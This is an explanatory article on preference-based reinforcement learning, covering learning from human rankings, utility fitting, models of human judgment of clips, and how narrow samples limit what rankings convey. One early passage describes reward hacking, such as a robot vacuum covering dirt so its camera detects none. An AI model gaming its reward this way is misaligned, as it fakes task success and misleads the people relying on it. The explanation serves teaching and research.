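# Preference-based reinforcement learning with active query selection

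## Learning from rankings instead of a reward function

In preference-based reinforcement learning, a system performs a task in two or more ways, a person ranks the results, and the system infers what to aim for from many such rankings. A programmer doesn't have to write a numerical score for good behaviour before training starts, as ordinary reinforcement learning requires. In the active variant, the system also chooses which comparisons to ask for, because the person's time is usually the scarcest resource.

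The person can rank only the behaviour the system shows her. If the runs she sees never differ in some respect she cares about, her rankings carry no information about it, and the system may learn behaviour she would have rejected on sight. Much of the research is therefore about how to produce varied behaviour and how to choose the comparisons the system can learn most from.

### States, policies and returns

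Suppose a small cleaning robot has to cross a room to its charging dock. Its *state* at any moment is its position, the direction it faces, and its sensor readings. An *action* is something it can do next, such as driving forward or turning. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and a *trajectory* is one recorded run of a policy from start to finish. The same policy can produce many trajectories because wheels slip and sensors misread.

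A *reward* is a number that the robot receives at each step. Suppose it gets 1 on reaching the dock and 0 everywhere else. The *return* of a policy π is the reward it collects over a whole run, averaged over the trajectories it may produce, with later rewards counting for less:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=0}^{\infty} \gamma^h r_h\right]$$

Here h counts the time steps, r_h is the reward at step h, and γ is a discount factor below 1. With γ = 0.9, a robot that docks at step 5 gets a return of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, and one that docks at step 10 gets about 0.35. Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for a policy with the highest return.

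### When nobody can write the reward or perform the task

Under the docking reward, a robot that scrapes every chair leg on its way earns as much as a careful one that takes the same time. The designer can penalise scraping, but then she has to decide how many seconds a scratched chair leg is worth. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, count such trade-offs among four difficulties of reward design. Another is reward hacking, where the system collects the reward without doing the task. For example, a robot vacuum that earns reward when its camera detects no dirt may cover the dirt up. The reward also has to both define the goal and guide the learner towards it, and a designer can easily get the balance wrong. The fourth difficulty is that some events should never happen, but an infinite penalty breaks the standard algorithms,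 so designers fall back on an arbitrary finite one. Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, cite a medical treatment study that set the reward for a patient's death at −60.

A person who cannot write a reward function may still be able to demonstrate the task. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that her demonstration is close to optimal and looks for a reward function under which it scores higher than the policies the system has built so far. But Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that demonstrations generally do not determine the reward robustly, that the learner struggles to surpass its teacher, and that people often do not perform a task the way they would want a machine to perform it.

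*Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) was motivated by swarm robotics. A swarm consists of many small and possibly unreliable robots. The designer knows what she wants from the whole swarm but not what each robot should do to bring that about, a problem the paper compares to designing the behaviour of an ant so that the colony accomplishes a task. She therefore has no reward to give the individual robot, and she can hardly take its place and show it what to do. Simulation helps little, because the computation it requires grows faster than the number of robots, and small manufacturing differences between them make its predictions inaccurate. A person can still watch two runs and tell which came closer to the goal. This literature calls her the *expert*, although she need not be able to perform the task.

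Learning without a human demonstration took more rounds in *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), which tested the active version of the method, also called APRIL, against inverse reinforcement learning on two simulated problems. Inverse reinforcement learning received a good trajectory at the start, while APRIL received only one bit per round, indicating whether the new run beat the best one so far. On a cancer-treatment problem, inverse reinforcement learning found the optimal policy in its second round, and APRIL caught up after 15. On a problem in which a car must rock its way out of a valley, inverse reinforcement learning took 7 rounds and APRIL took 15. So a good human demonstration can replace many rankings when someone can supply one. Inverse reinforcement learning normally also needs a model of the environment, to work out the best policy for each guessed reward, and descriptive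 features chosen by someone who knows the task, such as a car's speed or whether it has hit a pedestrian.

### The loop

The method of 2011 begins with two policies, which the robot runs and the expert puts in order. After that it repeats four steps.

1. The robot runs a new policy for a fixed time while the expert watches. The trajectory she sees is a *demonstration*, here always one that the system gives to the person.
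2. The expert ranks it against earlier demonstrations. In the 2011 version she places it among all of them. In APRIL she compares it only with the *incumbent*, the best trajectory she has seen so far.
3. The system refits its *utility estimate*, a function that scores trajectories so as to agree with her rankings. Akrour and colleagues call it the policy return estimate, since it stands in for the return that nobody could write down.
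4. The system generates new policies, scores them, and picks one to show next.

One of their experiments shows how much the utility estimate helps. A simulated robot with eight short-range infrared sensors had to cross a maze to a target zone. In the fourth step, the system randomly varied its current policy, seven variants at a time for ten rounds, and used the utility estimate to choose which of the roughly seventy policies to show the expert. On average, the robot reached the target zone after 39 demonstrations, while a version that used the expert's preferences directly, without the estimate, needed 140. The researchers had aimed to use between a few dozen and a couple of hundred rankings, because they thought no one would be willing to provide many more.

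Later systems keep training while they wait for a person's answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes three processes that run in parallel. The first trains the policy on the current utility estimate, the second picks pairs of short clips from the policy's recent runs and sends them to a person, and the third refits the estimate to all the answers so far.

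Every version of the loop involves three separate decisions. The first is which candidates to include in the *candidate pool*. In the maze, the pool held some seventy policies per round, all variations on a current favourite. The second is which candidates to show the expert. The system picks them using a score, its *selection criterion*, and each request to compare is a *query*. The third is how to use the answers. Wirth and colleagues distinguish methods that fit a utility estimate, methods that learn to predict the expert's choice between two options, and methods that adjust the policy directly. A system can get one of these decisions right and still fail on another. If every robot in the pool follows the left-hand wall, no selection criterion will reveal that the expert would have preferred the right-hand one. Similarly, an informative answer is wasted if the utility estimate can't represent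 what the expert noticed.

### What active learning promises

The hope that carefully chosen queries will reduce the number needed comes from *active learning*, the study of learners that choose which examples a person will label. A textbook example is the search for a threshold, in which a mark is hidden at one of 1,024 positions along a line and a person will say whether it lies to the left or right of any given point. Asking about the middle of the remaining positions halves them each time, so ten questions locate the mark, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A learner that asks about random points may need hundreds of questions before two of them fall just either side of the right position.

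According to *Activized Learning* (2011), log₂(m) + 1 well-chosen labels are as useful as m random ones, so 11 labels can replace 1,024. To reduce its error to ε, a passive learner needs on the order of 1/ε labels, while an active learner needs on the order of log(1/ε). *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) cautions that savings this large typically appear only when the rule to be learned is simple and the label errors are benign.

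Learning from rankings is partly similar. The mark's remaining possible positions correspond to the *version space*, the set of all utility functions consistent with every ranking so far. Each new answer removes the functions that predict the opposite answer, and a query that splits the set evenly removes the most in the worst case.

The comparison with searching for a threshold fails because the two searches have different goals. *APRIL* explicitly aims for a competent policy, and treats an accurate utility estimate as only a means to it. Suppose one version of the cleaning robot spins on the spot and another drives into the wall. Asking which is worse might split the version space in half, but the answer would do little to help any robot reach its dock. APRIL therefore scores a query by how good the better of its two options is likely to be.

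In practice, a preference learner also has to generate its own questions by running policies, whereas the points on the line already exist. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, observe that there is no natural supply of such queries to sample at random, and conclude that active selection is essential. People also make mistakes, and in plain halving a single wrong answer discards the half that contains the mark, and no later answer can recover it.

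### From robots to language models

Kaufmann and colleagues trace the field to two independent papers from 2011. In the method of Cheng and colleagues, the system simulates each available action from a given state, follows its current policy from there, and learns to rank the actions from the results. No person takes part, and the comparisons in the first experiments come from a known reward function. Akrour and colleagues had an expert rank whole trajectories, and later work adopted their loop.

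Two 2012 papers focused on how to choose queries. APRIL kept the loop but changed the rule for picking the next demonstration, and it reports competent policies after a couple of dozen rankings. Wilson and colleagues shortened the runs the expert has to watch. Each of their queries is a pair of runs from the same starting state, ten time steps long in most of their tests, because they reasoned that a person can judge a snippet more easily than a complete solution.

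Christiano and colleagues describe their basic approach as the same as APRIL's and their way of collecting comparisons as close to that of Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli. Their contribution was to apply these ideas at a larger scale. Earlier methods had relied on utility estimates that were linear in a set of features and on tasks with few moving parts, whereas they used deep neural networks on Atari games and on simulated robots with dozens of joints. Contractors compared clips one to two seconds long, averaging three to five seconds per query, so a whole experiment took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of a person's time. They estimate that they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as the earlier work with less than ten times the human effort.

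Researchers soon applied the method to text. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied it to continuations of a passage, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) to pairs of summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) used it to train general assistants, and people preferred the answers of its 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. By then the usual name was *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Kaufmann and colleagues treat this as a broader term than preference-based reinforcement learning, since it also covers feedback such as corrections and comments in ordinary language.

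Most experiments on query selection use a *simulated expert*, a program that ranks trajectories by a reward the learner never sees. The one behind the maze result above ranked a run higher if it came closer to the target zone or got there sooner. In APRIL's cancer problem, the simulated expert favoured the treatment that ended with the smallest sum of tumour size and toxicity. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli's compared trajectories against a target policy and made random errors. Christiano and colleagues used an error-free simulated expert as well as human contractors.

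Researchers use simulated experts because a program can answer thousands of queries for free, gives the same answers to every method under test, and lets them measure exactly how far the learner ended up from the goal. But real people are less consistent. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) describes a benchmark in which two leading algorithms did well with an error-free simulated expert and markedly worse once its answers became more random. A simulated expert's answers also depend only on the few quantities in its hidden reward. A person watching the cleaning robot might object to the noise or to the way it startles the cat, but an experiment whose hidden reward measures only the distance to the dock cannot show whether the learner took either into account.

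## How rankings become an estimate of the expert's utility

The utility estimate must score trajectories the expert has never seen, using only her rankings of those she has seen. This works only if trajectories she would judge alike also have similar descriptions in the system, so the designer must choose how to describe trajectories before fitting the estimate.

### Scoring behaviour instead of parameters

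In the 2011 maze experiment, the policy was a small neural network with 121 weights, which turned the robot's sensor readings into commands for two motors. These weights are a poor input for the utility estimate, even though the system varies them to generate new policies. *APRIL* explains that a small change in the weights can change the behaviour by an arbitrarily large amount, depending on the robot's surroundings. Suppose a robot turns left at an obstacle, but only by a narrow margin. A small change to one weight may make it turn right instead and end up in a different part of the maze. Two policies with almost identical weights can therefore deserve opposite rankings.

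The system describes a policy by what the robot does when following it. At each time step, the robot logs its sensor readings and motor commands as one list of numbers. If this list differs from every stored list by more than a threshold ε in at least one number, the system stores it as a new *sensorimotor state*. The system represents a trajectory by the share of time the robot spent in or near each state. Suppose the cleaning robot has three states: driving in the open, driving along a wall, and pushing against an obstacle. A run with 80% of its time in the open and 20% along a wall becomes (0.8, 0.2, 0).

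This *behavioural representation* needs no knowledge of the task, and it can grow as runs reach new states, with earlier runs getting a 0 for each new state. In the 2011 experiments, with ε set to 0.45, it compressed runs, including the 2,000-step runs in the maze, into fewer than 1,000 numbers. A finer threshold would distinguish more behaviours, but the number of states grows exponentially with the precision. The shares also discard the order of events, so two runs that pass through the same states in opposite orders look the same. The representation is also limited to what the robot senses. Its infrared sensors reached six centimetres, so all places far from a wall looked alike.

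Akrour and colleagues ran the maze task with both the behavioural representation and the raw weights as input, averaging over 41 runs. The behavioural representation produced the saving described earlier, from 140 demonstrations to 39. With the raw weights, the estimate learned very little and gave no speed-up. However, the estimate was a linear function of its input, and a more flexible function might have learned more from the raw weights. On a second task, in which two robots had to explore an arena while staying close together, the behavioural version needed about a tenth as many demonstrations as the version without an estimate. A simulated expert did the ranking in this task too.

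### Fitting weights to the rankings

The utility estimate in these experiments is a weighted sum. Each sensorimotor state k has a weight w_k, and a trajectory u with shares u_1, u_2 and so on scores

$$U(u) = \langle w, u \rangle = \sum_k w_k u_k$$

The weights come from a *ranking support vector machine*, a standard method for learning to put things in order. It solves the problem

$$\min_{w,\,\xi} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)} \xi_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \langle w, u_i \rangle - \langle w, u_j \rangle \ge 1 - \xi_{ij}, \quad \xi_{ij} \ge 0$$

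for every pair in which the expert preferred u_i to u_j. The constraint requires the preferred trajectory to score at least 1 more than the other, a gap known as the *margin*. The *slack* ξ_ij lets a pair fall short of the margin at a price of λ per unit, so that one inconsistent answer does not make the problem insoluble. The first term keeps the weights small. Without it, the system could reach any margin by taking weights that put the runs in the right order and multiplying them by a large number.

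Suppose the expert has watched three runs of the cleaning robot, A = (0.8, 0.2, 0), B = (0.5, 0.5, 0) and C = (0.2, 0.8, 0). She prefers A to B and B to C, and the system allows no slack. A − B and B − C both equal (0.3, −0.3, 0), so both rankings impose the same condition:

$$0.3\,w_1 - 0.3\,w_2 \ge 1, \quad \text{or} \quad w_1 - w_2 \ge \tfrac{10}{3}$$

The preference for A over C follows automatically, because A − C is twice as large. The third weight appears in no constraint and could only make the sum of squares bigger, so it has to be 0. For a fixed difference between w_1 and w_2, the sum of squares is smallest when the two lie equally far on either side of zero. The solution is therefore

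$$w = \left(\tfrac{5}{3}, -\tfrac{5}{3}, 0\right)$$

which gives A a score of 1, B a score of 0 and C a score of −1. The system can now score runs that nobody has ranked. For example, (0.9, 0.1, 0) gets 4/3, so the system expects the expert to prefer it to A. With slack and a low price for it, the weights shrink. At λ = 1, counting all three pairs, they become (5/6, −5/6, 0), which keeps the order but leaves neighbouring runs only half a point apart.

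The third weight is zero only because none of the three runs pushed against an obstacle, so the estimate would not penalise a run that did. All the weights depend on the runs seen so far. Akrour and colleagues point out that a state can get a high weight early in training, when reaching it distinguishes the better runs, and lose that weight later.

A ranking of two whole runs does not show which moments decided it. This estimate does not need to know, because it scores each run as a whole. Wirth and colleagues contrast it with estimates that give each step its own utility and add these utilities up. The neural network of Christiano and colleagues does the latter. Its output can be used directly as the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning, but the method must assume that the expert judges a run by a sum over its steps.

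### From a margin to a probability

The support vector machine asks for the same margin whether the expert found a comparison obvious or nearly tossed a coin. The *Bradley–Terry model* instead turns the gap between two utilities into the probability of each answer:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{U(A)}}{e^{U(A)} + e^{U(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(U(A) - U(B))}}$$

With the scores above, the expert picks A over B with 73% probability and A over C with 88% probability. Two trajectories with equal utility get 50% each. The system fits the model by searching for the utility function that makes her actual answers most probable. It does this by minimising the *cross-entropy loss*, the average of −log P over her answers.

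The two methods differ most clearly when the expert's answers conflict. Suppose she compares A with B ten times and picks A nine times. The Bradley–Terry fit gives a utility gap of ln 9, or about 2.2. If she picks A only six times, the gap falls to ln 1.5, or about 0.4. A support vector machine with a large penalty on slack gives a gap of 1 in both cases. Unlike the support vector machine, the Bradley–Terry fit therefore uses her inconsistency to estimate how strongly she prefers A.

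When the expert's answers are perfectly consistent, no finite set of weights fits them best. In the example with A, B and C, both of her answers become more probable each time all the weights are doubled. The system therefore needs a penalty on large weights or a prior assumption about how large they are likely to be.

### Keeping every utility that fits

The weights (5/3, −5/3, 0) are one of infinitely many sets consistent with the expert's answers. Any w with w_1 greater than w_2 ranks A above B and B above C, whatever its third weight. All such w make up the version space, which covers exactly half of all possible directions for w. The answer about A and B ruled out the other half, and the answer about B and C ruled out nothing more because it follows from the first under a linear utility.

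Now take a fourth run, D = (0, 0, 1), in which the robot spends all its time pushing against an obstacle. The best fit gives B and D the same score, 0, although the expert has ranked B below A and has never seen anything like D. A system that keeps only the best fit therefore cannot distinguish a run the expert finds mediocre from one it has no information about. The version space preserves this difference, because B beats A under none of its utility functions, while D beats A under about 39% of them if every direction counts equally.

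This is why Akrour and colleagues based the choice of queries in APRIL on the whole version space. They accept that real experts make mistakes, which could leave no utility function consistent with all the answers. But they expect only a few dozen rankings and far more sensorimotor states than that, so they assume that some set of weights will always fit. Even if the version space is never empty, a mistaken answer still removes the expert's true utility function from it. Averaging over the whole space is also intractable when w has many dimensions, so APRIL approximates the centre of the space with the support vector machine's solution. This approximation gets worse as the number of dimensions grows.

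A *posterior* keeps all the utility functions too, but gives each one a weight instead of accepting or rejecting it. By Bayes' rule, the weight of a utility function U after a set of answers is

$$P(U \mid \text{answers}) \propto P(U) \prod_i P(\text{answer}_i \mid U)$$

where P(U) is its weight before any answers came in. The version space is the special case in which each answer has a probability of either 1 or 0. Suppose the system is considering just two utility functions, equally likely at the start. One scores A a point above B, and the other scores B a point above A. If the expert picks A, the Bradley–Terry model moves the weights to 73% and 27%. A second answer in favour of A moves them to 88% and 12%, while a second answer in favour of B returns them to 50% each. With a version space, the first answer would eliminate one function and the contradictory second answer would eliminate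 the other. Methods that choose queries for an error-prone expert rely on this tolerance.

For a linear utility, a trajectory's average score over the posterior equals its score under the average weights. The posterior also gives the spread around that score, which shows where another answer would help. Using the posterior takes more computation, though, because most methods of this kind approximate it by drawing many random samples, as Wirth and colleagues report. They describe the single most likely fit as more optimistic because it disregards the uncertainty.

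### What people's choices track

Fitting any of these models to short clips also requires an assumption about how the expert judges a clip that stops before the task is over. Most methods assume that the expert prefers the clip with the larger sum of rewards, called its *partial return*. *SP3O* (August 2026) still describes this as the assumption behind most existing work.

Suppose each step costs the cleaning robot 1 point until it docks. In one clip it starts five steps from the dock and moves two steps closer. In another it starts at the same place and moves two steps further away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the expert is equally likely to choose either, although almost anyone would pick the first.

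In 2022, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge a clip by its *regret*, meaning how far its actions fall short of the best available ones. Let V*(s) be the return from state s onwards if the robot acts optimally, and Q*(s, a) the return if it first takes action a and acts optimally after that. For a clip σ,

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

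$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,\text{regret}(\sigma_1) - \text{regret}(\sigma_2)}}$$

The second formula is still the Bradley–Terry model, with negative regret in place of summed reward. When actions have no random effects, a clip's regret is the value of its first state minus the total of its rewards and its last state's value. The regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 for the clip that approaches the dock and −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 for the one that retreats. The model now gives the first clip a 98% chance of being preferred. In another of the paper's examples, one car speeds towards a brick wall it has not yet hit, while a second escapes the wall with a scrape. Partial return is higher for the first car, because only the second has lost any reward so far.

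Knox and colleagues prove that if the expert compared every possible pair of clips infinitely often and judged by regret, her answers would determine a reward function with the right optimal policies. Judging by partial return doesn't guarantee this. If a designer adds the same constant to the reward at every step, the difference between two clips of equal length stays the same, so her answers don't depend on the constant. But the constant can change the best policy. If it makes the robot gain a point per step instead of losing one, the robot does best by never docking.

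Partial return also fails when the expert makes no errors and outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a gamble has equal chances of winning some amount or losing 10, and a safe option is worth 0. An expert who ranks outcomes by partial return puts the win first, the safe option second and the loss last, whether the win is worth 9 or 11, even though the gamble is worth taking only if the win exceeds 10. Occasional errors would help here because, as in the Bradley–Terry model, they reveal the strength of a preference.

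These results assume that people follow one model or the other. To find out which model fits real people better, Knox and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. The van lost 1 or 2 points per move depending on the road surface, with smaller adjustments for coins and roadblocks. It gained 50 points at its destination and lost 50 if it hit a sheep. The instructions expressed the points as dollars. Each worker then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who misunderstood the task or were inattentive, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

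Regret predicted people's answers better than partial return did. The cross-entropy loss was 0.69 for random guessing, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 50%, 54% and 57% for the answer a person actually gave, so both models left most of the variation unexplained. In a separate test, among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to favour the clip that improved the van's prospects more, which supports the idea that they look beyond the end of the clip.

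The researchers also divided the answers into training sets of different sizes and learned a reward function from each. With about 18 to 90 answers, regret led to near-optimal policies more often than partial return. With about 180 or more, both always led to near-optimal policies, although regret usually scored slightly higher. Regret's advantage therefore matters most when answers are scarce, as does active selection. The researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to help partial return, which performed worse than random behaviour without them, so the advantage did not come from choosing clips that favoured regret.

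The experiment is a limited test of regret. It covered a single game whose rewards people had just learned, and the van's moves had no random effects. Without random effects, regret ranks clips that start from the same place exactly as a simpler rule would, one that adds the rewards collected to the value of where the clip ends. The 2022 data therefore cannot show which of the two people use. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) treats them as separate models, and they can rank clips differently when chance affects the outcome. For example, someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has made a bad decision with a good outcome, so the clip does badly on regret but well on the simpler rule.

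The regret model also assumes that people can recognise the best action and that they imagine the robot acting optimally once the clip ends. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, relax this by scoring a clip as the sum of its rewards plus the value the person expects from its last state, whether or not she is right. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, keep the regret formula but replace the optimal policy with the one the person believes the system will follow. Their example is a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver but dangerous for a mediocre one. If the person wrongly assumes perfect driving, she will prefer the cliff road, and the car she trains may drive off the cliff. In their experiment, changing what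 participants believed about the system's abilities significantly shifted their preferences.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people follow a chosen model. In one experiment, about 40 people in each group compared clips from the delivery game. One group saw each clip's partial return, another saw its regret, and a third saw neither. Seeing either number shifted people's answers towards the corresponding model (p < 0.01), and the answers led to better reward functions when the learner assumed that model. In a second experiment, with ten people per group, the researchers taught people to apply one of the models. This also shifted their answers towards that model. Training in regret helped learning, but the reward functions learned from people trained in partial return performed comparatively poorly. When people trained on the delivery game moved to a different game, the partial-return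 training carried over but the regret training did not. The researchers suspect fatigue, since regret is harder to work out. Rewording the question alone had significant effects for some models and settings but not for others.

People's answers depend partly on how the question is asked and what they believe about the system, so a learner that assumes one fixed rule will misinterpret some answers. The evidence supports looking beyond summed reward more strongly than it supports any particular replacement. That evidence is also narrow, since Knox is an author of all three of these studies with human participants.

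Comparing whole trajectories can reduce the problem. If two runs start in the same state, finish the task and involve no chance, partial return and regret make identical predictions. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses whole trajectories for this reason, though this makes it harder to tell which part of a run led to the preference. Language models mostly avoid the problem because, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note, their training usually treats a complete answer as a single step. The problem returns when people judge unfinished reasoning. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people may prefer a partial solution that has earned no reward yet because they can see where it is heading.

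## What a narrow sample prevents the expert from conveying

The expert's rankings carry information only about the ways in which the trajectories differ, whatever rule she uses to judge them. The Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017) remarks in passing that the range of valid options matters for characterising someone's values. If the utility is linear, simple algebra shows exactly what a narrow range leaves undetermined.

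### Rankings constrain only the differences shown

When the utility is a weighted sum, the gap between two trajectories u and v is

$$U(u) - U(v) = \langle w, u - v \rangle$$

The support vector machine requires this gap to exceed a margin, and the Bradley–Terry model turns it into a probability. Neither uses anything else about the two runs. Now suppose that some change z to the weights satisfies ⟨z, u − v⟩ = 0 for every pair the expert has compared. Then the weights w and w + cz predict the same answers for those pairs, however large c is, and more answers about the same pairs would still fit both equally well. The answers can determine the weights only within the *span* of the differences u − v between compared runs, which is the set of all directions formed by scaling and adding those differences.

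The cleaning robot's runs are again A = (0.8, 0.2, 0), B = (0.5, 0.5, 0) and C = (0.2, 0.8, 0), but the third number now records the share of time spent too close to people. An expert whose true weights are (1, 0, −10) likes the robot to drive in the open, doesn't mind walls, and strongly dislikes it crowding people. She ranks A above B and B above C, as before. But an expert with weights (1, 0, 0) would rank them the same way, and so would one with weights (1, 0, 10), who strongly likes the robot to crowd people. All the differences between A, B and C are multiples of (0.3, −0.3, 0), so the third weight never affects an answer.

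Let D be the run (0.9, 0, 0.1), in which the robot avoids the wall by cutting close to people for a tenth of the time. The fitted weights (5/3, −5/3, 0) give D a score of 1.5 and A a score of 1. The expert's true utilities are −0.1 for D and 0.8 for A. The system therefore ranks D first, although the expert would rank it last.

A single comparison of A with D exposes the error. She picks A, which contradicts the old weights, and refitting without slack gives (20/3, 10/3, −10). Crowding people now has the lowest weight by a wide margin. The order is still slightly wrong, because D ties with B and beats C. If she also ranks C above D, the weights become (40/3, 10, −70/3), and all four runs are in the correct order.

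| Run | True utility | Fit to A, B and C | After A beats D | After C also beats D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 1 | 6 | 12.7 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 11.7 |
| C | 0.2 | −1 | 4 | 10.7 |
| D | −0.1 | 1.5 | 5 | 9.7 |

The last set of weights is the true set multiplied by 10/3, with 10 added to each weight. Neither change affects any ranking. The shares in each run add up to 1, so adding 10 to every weight adds 10 to every score. The match is exact only because the expert happens to prefer C to D by the same amount as A to B. But no number of answers about A, B and C alone could have produced these weights.

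Keeping the whole version space doesn't supply the missing information either. If every direction for the weights counts equally, about 83% of the utility functions consistent with her first two answers rank D above A. A majority vote among them would therefore also be wrong, although the version space at least retains the correct functions. Similarly, if a prior treats the three weights as independent, a thousand answers about A, B and C leave the distribution of the third weight unchanged.

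Because the support vector machine gives a weight of 0 to anything absent from the ranked runs, its estimate also fails to reward the robot for discovering new sensorimotor states, as Akrour and colleagues point out in *APRIL*.

A neural network has no separate weight for each state, so it would not necessarily give crowding a weight of zero. It would still give D some score, but that score would depend on how the network happens to extrapolate from its training runs, not on the expert's judgment of D.

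### Near-duplicates, failures and shared blind spots

A sample can be narrow because its runs are nearly identical. Suppose every query resembles a choice between A and (0.79, 0.21, 0). Under the true weights A is better by 0.01, so in the Bradley–Terry model the expert picks it 50.25% of the time. Distinguishing that from a coin toss by two standard errors takes roughly 160,000 answers, while comparing A with C takes about 50. Showing the expert runs that differ more is therefore far more effective than collecting more answers about near-duplicates.

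Runs can also differ a great deal and all be bad. Early in training, the cleaning robot may never leave its corner, spinning left in one run and right in another. The expert has no reason to prefer either, so if she has to choose, she chooses at random. A Bradley–Terry fit to many such answers will give the two directions about the same utility, while a support vector machine may record a preference she doesn't have. Neither method learns what she wants from a robot that crosses the room, because she hasn't seen one do it.

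The expert has no such trouble with A, B and C. The runs differ visibly, and she ranks them easily and consistently. They are alike in only one way that matters to her, which is that the robot always keeps its distance from people. This makes the gap hard to notice. Developers often test a utility estimate by holding back some comparisons and checking whether it predicts the answers. Here it would predict them all, because the robot keeps its distance in the held-back runs too. The fault would appear only in a test on runs outside the sample.

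Adding D to the sample does not help if the system compares it with a run that crowds people just as much. Suppose the other option is E = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), in which the robot also spends a tenth of its time too close to people. The difference between D and E is (0.3, −0.3, 0), the same as between A and B. The expert may strongly dislike both runs, but she can only say which is better. She picks D, and the system learns again that she prefers the open to the wall. To express her objection to the crowding, she needs to compare D with a run in which the robot keeps its distance.

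How the system pairs the runs matters even more when they have no features in common and each has its own utility. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, treat this as a special case in which comparisons act as links in a network. If the network is connected, the answers can determine all the utilities up to a shared constant. But if the expert compares Monday's runs only with each other and Tuesday's runs only with each other, we can't tell from her answers whether Tuesday's best run is better than Monday's worst, even though she has seen every run.

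### Measuring coverage

The formal work on this problem mostly concerns *offline* preference learning, in which the system has a fixed set of comparisons and cannot ask for more. Its results depend on how well those comparisons cover a *target policy*, meaning a good policy that the system should be able to match. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give this measure for a linear utility:

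$$C = \sqrt{x^\top \Sigma^{-1} x}, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (u_i - v_i)(u_i - v_i)^\top$$

Here u_i and v_i are the two runs in comparison i, and n is the number of comparisons. The vector x is the average description of the target policy's runs minus that of some reference, such as the runs already in the data. The matrix Σ measures how much the compared runs differed in each direction. C is small if the target differs from the reference in directions where the compared runs also differed a lot. C is infinite if any part of x lies outside the span of the differences between compared runs.

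If A is the reference and the target policy always produces D, the coefficient C is infinite when the data compare only options A, B and C. If a fraction f of the comparisons set A against D and the rest involve only A, B and C, the coefficient is 1/√f, which is 2 when f is 1/4 and 10 when f is 1/100. In the theorem of Zhan and colleagues, the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows with the square of this coefficient, so the data set with f = 1/100 would have to be 25 times as large as the one with f = 1/4. Coverage is therefore a matter of degree, and even a very large data set can cover a policy poorly.

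The reference is needed because a comparison reveals only differences. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with two actions described by (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them gives no information about the weight of the first feature, so the first action looks poorly covered when judged alone. But both actions have that feature to the same degree, so its weight doesn't affect which is better. Subtracting the second action's description from the first cancels the shared feature and removes the problem.

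They also prove that every learner's worst-case loss depends on coverage. For data sets with d features and a bound Λ on a closely related coverage term, every learner has some problem on which it loses at least a constant times Λ√(d/n). Their own method matches this rate up to a constant factor.

For nonlinear utilities, Zhan and colleagues replace the formula with a ratio. They divide each candidate utility function's error on the gap between the target and the reference by its typical error on the pairs in the data. The coverage coefficient is the largest such ratio. It is large when some function could closely fit all the expert's comparisons and still be badly wrong about the target. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) applies the same definition to language models, with prompts and answers in place of trajectories.

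The expert may also be unable to express what she wants even when the robot has shown every action at every stage of a run. Suppose each run goes down a hall and then through a kitchen, and the robot either hurries through both or goes slowly through both. The expert sees both speeds in each place, but her answers depend only on the total value of hurrying across the two. If she wants the robot to hurry down the hall and slow down in the kitchen, no ranking of these runs can convey that.

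Offline reinforcement learning with a reward observed at every step commonly relies on data that cover the target policy's states and actions at each step. Zhan and colleagues prove that this coverage can be insufficient when the expert compares whole runs. In some problems, the learner's expected loss doesn't shrink as comparisons accumulate, even if the true reward is a sum over steps. Covering whole runs is a much stronger requirement. In the paper's examples, each state and action is at most C times as common under the target policy as in the data at each step, but some whole run is C^H times as common, where H is the number of steps. With C = 2 and H = 10, that run is 1,024 times as common under the target policy as in the data.

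### Whether the system needs the whole utility

One could object that the system only needs to produce a competent policy, so it doesn't have to learn everything the expert cares about. If the trained robot never goes near people, the value of the third weight doesn't matter, and learning it would waste the expert's time.

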